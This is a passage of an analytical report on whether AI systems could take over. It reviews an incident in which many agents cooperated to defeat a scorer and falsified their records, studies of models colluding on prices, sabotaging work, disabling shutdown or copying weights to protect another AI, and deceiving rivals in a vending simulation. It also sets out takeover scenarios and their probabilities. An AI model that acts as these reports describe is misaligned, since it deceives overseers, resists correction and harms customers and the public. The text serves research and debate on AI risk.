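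At other times the rules failed. One agent proposed a risky action and allowed about 40 seconds for objections, too little time for anyone to reply. Another asked for its work to be left alone, but somebody overwrote it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had posted signing keys and the group had exchanged 429 signed messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Signatures also don't solve the problem of trusted agreements, because they prove only who sent a message, and the sender may still break an agreement.

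Working as a group let the agents do things that none could have done alone, such as learning part of the command that started the scorer after an agent's run had ended. They also falsified small parts of their own records. Their main project didn't succeed in the week that Wijk and colleagues studied, though most of the leading agents stopped running on 12 July, apparently because of something outside their control. More than a thousand agents worked for several days without discovering that the check they were trying to defeat didn't exist.

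### Was the cooperation unprompted?

Nobody told the agents in July to work together, but their training had prepared them for it. OpenAI trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and gave its models a tool for dividing up work. In rare cases during training, agents found their own ways to exchange messages when the tool was switched off. Some of them did better as a result, so training reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were supposed to keep separate, rose sharply.

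The behaviour also depended heavily on the test conditions. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software from its public products. This figure comes from an evaluation that OpenAI itself created after the incident.

These findings count against the strong form of the unity assumption. The agents cooperated because they had been trained to, they had the same problem, and helping usually took little effort. This is only partly reassuring, because other developers also train their models to work in teams, so systems from several companies might develop the same tendency to cooperate.

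The evidence about how the agents behaved as a group has serious gaps. The outside researchers agreed with OpenAI to answer only seven questions. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential information from their report. They couldn't run the main model. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of it. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objects that the researchers apparently couldn't repeat the events with one condition changed. Without such an experiment, nobody can tell how much of the cooperation came from the impossible tasks and how much from the model's training.

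### Teams with one shared task

AI agents often work together badly even when they have good reason to cooperate. *CooperBench* (2026) gave pairs of agents more than 600 programming jobs in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. The agents could message each other, but their success rate was on average 30 per cent lower than when a single agent did both parts. They sent vague or badly timed messages, broke commitments, and misjudged what their partners were doing.

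In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues examined seven systems in which several AI agents divide up a job, and sorted the failures into 14 types. Some agents ignored what other agents had told them, some withheld information that others needed, and some declared the work finished without checking it properly.

All of these agents had the same goal, so their failures came from a lack of skill. A takeover that needed many agents to act at exactly the right moment would be vulnerable to such mistakes. The Hugging Face attackers avoided much of this difficulty because hundreds of agents tried different ideas, and most could fail as long as one succeeded and told the others.

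### Copies with competing interests

Researchers can also give copies of one model a reason to compete. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had five copies of a model share a simulated lake that held up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents decided how much to catch and then talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to the lake's limit. Starting from a full lake, the five agents could each take 10 tonnes a month forever. If each took 15, only 25 tonnes would remain, and the stock would recover to 50.

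Most of the 15 models tested ran out of fish. The researchers ran similar tests with a shared pasture and with pollution. Across all three, even the best model kept the resource going for a full year in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents did worse when they couldn't talk to each other. They did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone caught as much as they did, so poor foresight seems to have been at least as important as greed. The models in this study are now more than two years old, and more capable ones might cooperate better simply because they have more foresight.

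Elif Akata and colleagues found a different weakness in a 2025 study in which language models played simple games repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once. In another game, two players wanted to choose the same option but each preferred a different one. The obvious solution was to take turns, but GPT-4 didn't, even with a partner that alternated. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

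Copies can also cooperate at someone else's expense without communicating. In 2024 the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing simulated firms. They told each copy to maximise its own firm's long-run profit and did not suggest collusion. Each copy could see past prices and sales and leave notes for itself, but it couldn't contact its rival. Over 300 rounds, the copies settled on prices above the competitive level, which raised both firms' profits and would have made their customers pay more.

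Small changes in wording affected prices. When the instructions reminded the agents that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. The agents' written plans suggest that they avoided undercutting each other partly because they feared a price war. This is an ordinary reason for rivals to cooperate if they expect to compete again, even without loyalty or a secret agreement.

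### Would a model protect another from shutdown?

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues tested whether models would protect another AI from being shut down. They gave seven models, from American and Chinese developers, simulated office work that would lead to the other AI's shutdown. They told each model about its past dealings with the other AI but never asked the model to protect it.

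Models sometimes protected the other AI anyway. They put deliberate errors in their work, changed settings to prevent the shutdown, pretended to comply, or copied the other AI's weights to a different machine. They did this more when the other AI had cooperated in the past, though some also protected one that hadn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes openly tried to persuade the user that shutting down the other AI would be wrong.

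It isn't clear why the models did this. They learned from text written by people, who often admire loyalty to a colleague, and they may have been playing a role that the story seemed to suggest. A model that lied for this reason would still be a poor monitor of other AIs. But the result is weak evidence that rival AIs would form a coalition. A model gives up very little by protecting a former colleague, whereas Agent-5 would have to let DeepCent-2 keep resources that Agent-5 could use for its own goals.

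### Different models with opposed goals

Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) came closer to testing rivals by entering models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They varied the chance that each round would be the last. As with the two conspirators, a rational player should defect when the game is likely to end soon.

The companies' models behaved quite differently. Google's exploited partners that were too trusting and mostly stopped cooperating when the game was likely to be short. OpenAI's kept cooperating even then, and did badly against hostile opponents. Anthropic's were the quickest to forgive. These were small models that their developers have since replaced, so the differences may not apply to today's systems. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AIs automatically side with each other, because a model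 that treated other AIs as natural allies would have had no reason to exploit them.

In a simulation that Andon Labs ran in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 both colluded with rival AI models and took advantage of them. The models ran competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each was told to do whatever it took to make as much money as possible, and they could email each other. Claude proposed that they all charge the same prices, $2.50 for most items and $3 for water, and its rivals agreed. It also directed them to expensive suppliers while keeping its own cheap ones secret. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ran out of stock and asked for help, Claude sold it chocolate bars at a 75 per cent markup.

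Rival models can therefore agree to act together against a third party, in this case the customers, without being told to. But this happened once, in a simulation, with a few thousand imaginary dollars at stake. The agreement was also easy to keep, since each model could see its rivals' prices and respond the next day if one of them cheated. Partners in a takeover would get no second chance, and any of them could warn the humans instead. The models couldn't do that in the vending machine simulation or the tournaments.

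## Does a takeover need all three assumptions?

An AI that works alone has no partner that could inform on it, but it may need a larger lead over humans. In this way, the assumptions about intelligence, physical power and unity can partly replace one another. Evidence against one assumption may therefore rule out one takeover scenario but not another.

### What each scenario needs

Large numbers of AI copies can substitute for a single superior mind, as in Karnofsky's scenario. Human helpers can also do the work of robots, at least until the AI tries to manage without people.

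| Scenario | Must AI be better than people at what decides the conflict? | Must it get things done in the physical world? | Must AI systems act together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's single AI | Yes, by a very large margin | Yes, through technology it invents | No, apart from its own instances |
| Karnofsky's copies | Only as a group | Yes, through human helpers and later robots | Yes, in huge numbers |
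| AI 2027 | Yes, by a large margin | Yes, through factories that governments allow | Yes, because a rival system exists |

All three scenarios need physical power, so Mueller's objection applies most widely. But the AIs get this power in different ways, so doubts about nanotechnology count mainly against MIRI's scenario and doubts about robots mainly against the other two. AI 2027 needs the AIs to unite only because DeepCent-2 is nearly as capable as Agent-5, which could ignore a rival that was years behind.

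Sotala (2018) suggests in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that a takeover could require even less intelligence. An AI would need only the "crucial capabilities" for a takeover, perhaps hacking, manipulation or biological warfare, and could be poor at everything else. It also might not have to escape from its owners. A company could follow an AI's advice so often, and with such good results, that no employee would risk their job by overruling it.

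Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, puts the trade-off into a formula. An agent's impact on the world is

IKC + KC + C,

where I is its intelligence, K is its knowledge of the task and C is its control, meaning the range of actions it is able and allowed to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. An agent with perfect intelligence and knowledge but a control score of 0.1 has an impact of 0.3. An agent with no intelligence or knowledge but a control score of 0.9 has an impact of 0.9.

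Luuk offers the formula as a rough sketch. Control matters most by construction, because it appears in every term. The formula also takes the amount of control as given, although an intelligent agent might obtain more. In Luuk's simulations of a purely digital task, an agent that deliberately chose the best available experiment 90 per cent of the time finished 8.6 times faster than one that did so 10 per cent of the time. When ten of the hundred steps required slow outside authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times faster. The simulations have a similar limitation to the formula, because the agent couldn't bribe or deceive the people who gave the authorisation.

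### Multiplying the probabilities

A sceptic may reply that a takeover still needs several unlikely things to happen together. Suppose the chance that AI gains a large enough lead in intelligence is 0.5, the chance that it gains enough physical power is 0.4, and the chance that enough AI systems act together is 0.5. Multiplying gives

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10.

This is correct only if the three are independent, so that learning about one gives no information about the others. They probably aren't. An AI far more capable than people would also be better at acquiring factories and at finding terms that other AIs would accept. If the chances of physical power and unity each rise to 0.8 once AI has its lead, the answer is

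0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The separate probabilities needn't change. Physical power still has an overall probability of 0.4 if its probability is 0.8 with the lead and zero without it. Unity still has an overall probability of 0.5 if its probability is 0.8 with the lead and 0.2 without it. The three separate figures are compatible with any probability from 0 to 0.4 that all three assumptions hold. If an AI with a large lead could win without allies, unity would drop out of the calculation, and the answer would be 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40.

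Yudkowsky calls the mistaken version of this calculation the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and put his chances at about 2 per cent, roughly the chance of winning six coin tosses in a row. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky thinks Silver hadn't imagined how much stronger Trump would look after surviving the early stages. Yudkowsky adds that people often overlook other routes to the same result and dislike giving any stage a very high probability, so a longer list of stages makes almost anything look unlikely.

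In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the blogger jefftk defends estimating the chance of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. Yudkowsky had criticised his estimate of the chance that future doctors could revive people frozen after death, but jefftk had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and could see only one plausible route. He points out that businesses successfully predict sales by multiplying the shares of customers who complete each step of a purchase. Businesses can measure those shares, but there are no comparable data for the steps of a takeover, such as a superintelligence obtaining a factory.

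The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a calculation of this kind in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He gave a 90 per cent chance that people will build superintelligent agents, 30 per cent that ordinary training will fail to make them safe, 30 per cent that better methods will fail too, 40 per cent that people won't shut the AI down after a near miss, and 80 per cent that it could then defeat humanity:

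0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks this commits the fallacy even though Bentham's Bulldog says he took the earlier steps into account. Harms shows that the same method can make disaster look likely. If humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence each year, it has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a century.

Only the last figure in Bentham's Bulldog's calculation is directly about whether an AI could win. Raising it from 80 to 100 per cent would increase the total from 2.6 to 3.2 per cent. He is optimistic mainly because he expects people to make AI safe or stop it in time, so he could accept nearly everything that takeover arguments assume about power and still arrive at a low estimate.

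In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also multiplies conditional probabilities, but he calls the result a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. One of the premises, as listed in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), is that power-seeking by some AI systems will grow "in aggregate" until it permanently disempowers humanity, which doesn't require the systems to cooperate.

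### When several routes share a premise

It is also possible to make a takeover look too likely by counting the same assumption several times. Suppose someone gives a 30 per cent chance each to takeover by a single AI, by many copies of one model and by a coalition of rivals. If these routes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

1 − 0.7³ = 0.66.

But perhaps no route can work unless AI systems can avoid shutdown while they build up their strength. Give that premise a probability of 0.4, and let each route succeed three-quarters of the time when it holds. Each route still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now

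0.4 × (1 − 0.25³) = 0.39.

Adding more routes can't raise the total above 0.4. The routes may also share the premise that AI systems would seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this part of the case for takeover depends on a strong version of instrumental convergence, which its leading defences fail to establish. If he is right, every route that depends on power-seeking becomes less likely.

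Engineers have ways to track such connections. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) discusses fault trees, which were first used on a large scale in a 1975 study of nuclear reactors. In a fault tree, an "AND" gate means that several things must all go wrong, and an "OR" gate means that one is enough. A Bayesian network can also represent how each event changes the probabilities of later ones.

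The probabilities are hard to obtain. If every step may depend on every earlier one, three steps require seven probabilities and ten require 1,023. Jackson and colleagues note that well-calibrated estimates are hard to get from experts. For a superintelligence, there are no past failures to check the estimates against.

### If AI systems don't unite

If AI systems don't automatically support each other, many of them might help people. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) describes a world in which humans control 99 per cent of resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't share human goals, controls 1 per cent. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI and with aligned AI to help it. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the unaligned AI does, humans should keep about 99 per cent of the influence over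 the future.

The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then use the same strategy, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

Christiano considers several ways the assumption could fail. One is that aligned AI might be slower or less capable because making it safe takes time and effort. Suppose the human side starts with 99 times the unaligned AI's resources and doubles them every year, while the AI doubles its own every nine months. If those rates held, people would have about 20 years (3 × log₂(99)) to respond before the AI caught up.

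Humans are also easier to hurt than software. They need food and breathable air, so an unaligned AI could threaten things that its own survival doesn't depend on. Christiano hopes that, in the worst case, aligned AIs could preserve people as digital copies until the fighting ended. The technology for this doesn't exist, and many people might refuse it. Harms worries that even if nearly all superintelligences were aligned, one could hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill all existing life. Having 99 per cent of the resources wouldn't help the aligned AIs much if defence were a hundred times harder than attack.

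In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai objects that an aligned AI may have to respect its user's mistakes. An unaligned AI can use a strategy too complicated for any person to understand, but people may not let their own AI copy it. Christiano answers that users would ask their AI to gain resources and keep them under human control, and would leave the choice of strategy to the AI, much as an investor leaves the details to a fund manager. He is more worried that some people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

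Even if strategy-stealing works, it only preserves the existing balance of influence. If most of the capable AI systems were unaligned, humans would start with the smaller share of it. The unaligned systems wouldn't need to unite, because each could gain influence separately.

### Wars between AIs

AI systems that refuse to cooperate with each other may still harm people. Sotala describes a scenario called "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many unaligned systems each fear that another will act first. They attempt takeovers that they expect to fail, because waiting would make their chances even worse.

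For example, suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of taking over if it acts today and a 60 per cent chance if it prepares for a year. With no rivals, it should wait. But if there is a 20 per cent chance each month that a rival will take over first, the AI has only a 0.8¹², or 7 per cent, chance of getting through the year. Waiting then gives it a 0.6 × 0.07, or about 4 per cent, chance of success, so it does better to act today. Even a small chance that a watchful human would stop it could deter it from acting if failure would leave it much worse off, but an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon would have little to lose.

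Most of these attempts would fail, but they could still cause great damage. Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage" for enough power to cause a global catastrophe that kills at least ten million people. This takes less power than a decisive strategic advantage, and an AI could have it without being able to rule anyone. The resulting disorder might also make the next attempt harder to stop.

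Human wars show that rivalry between powers can do little to protect the people caught between them. During the Thirty Years' War (1618–48), rival armies repeatedly crossed the German lands. Perhaps a fifth or more of the population died, mostly from hunger and disease, although the rulers who sent the armies had no common plan to kill the inhabitants.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any attack. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even selfish leaders have reasons to keep people reasonably healthy and content.

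If AI does most of the work better and more cheaply, those reasons become weaker. This can happen through steps that each look sensible to whoever takes them. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Those companies can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more people.

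Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, through investments or government payments, but make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford food. Making each AI do what its owner wants wouldn't be enough to prevent either outcome, because the owners are under pressure to replace people with AI.

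*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional, with no single AI behind it and no single event that defines it. AI would need to be better value than people at most jobs, and robots would have to do much of the physical work. It would not take a sudden attack or a coalition of AIs, so there would be no conspiracy for an informer to report. Grace (2022), *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlines the standard argument for AI risk, which requires either rapid destruction or a slow gain in power.

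This process fits the usual definition of takeover only loosely, because people would agree to many of the steps and the AIs might never try to gain control. It also leaves people far more time to react. They could tax AI companies, share out ownership or reserve some decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to undermine these efforts, but this is the least certain part of their argument. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Many are dictatorships that don't depend on their citizens' taxes, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

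*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. Disruption from AI could set off a political backlash or an economic crisis, which might slow that progress and give people another chance to respond, although competition between countries would work against a slowdown.

### Where optimists and pessimists disagree

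*Why They Disagree* is the largest attempt in this report to identify which premises divide the two sides. Its September 2026 version covers guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, from 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently broke each guest's remarks on AI risk into premises and conclusions, and a third combined their results. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 were about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future. The researchers classed 106 of these as pessimistic, 87 as optimistic and 16 as neutral.

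The models then compared 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments and found contradictory conclusions in 82 per cent of them. For each contradictory pair, they looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
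| What is true now or was in the past | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The rest of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. The two sides mostly agree about what AI is like today and which outcomes would be terrible, but they disagree about how AI will develop and what effects it will have. Evidence about how AI systems behave as they become more capable may therefore change more minds than additional facts about today's systems.

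The study compares LeCun, an optimist, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, new methods to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a lead, and personal AI assistants to block manipulative AIs the way spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and argues that people won't get a second chance after a failure. One of their root disagreements is whether a wide range of well-behaved AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, which is close to the question behind strategy-stealing.

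These results cover only the guests of one podcast, who may not be representative. The models may also have misread some of them, though two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. The optimists' most common argument, which ten speakers made, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Another was that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave living things. A person could hold both views and still believe that a superintelligence with such drives would win.
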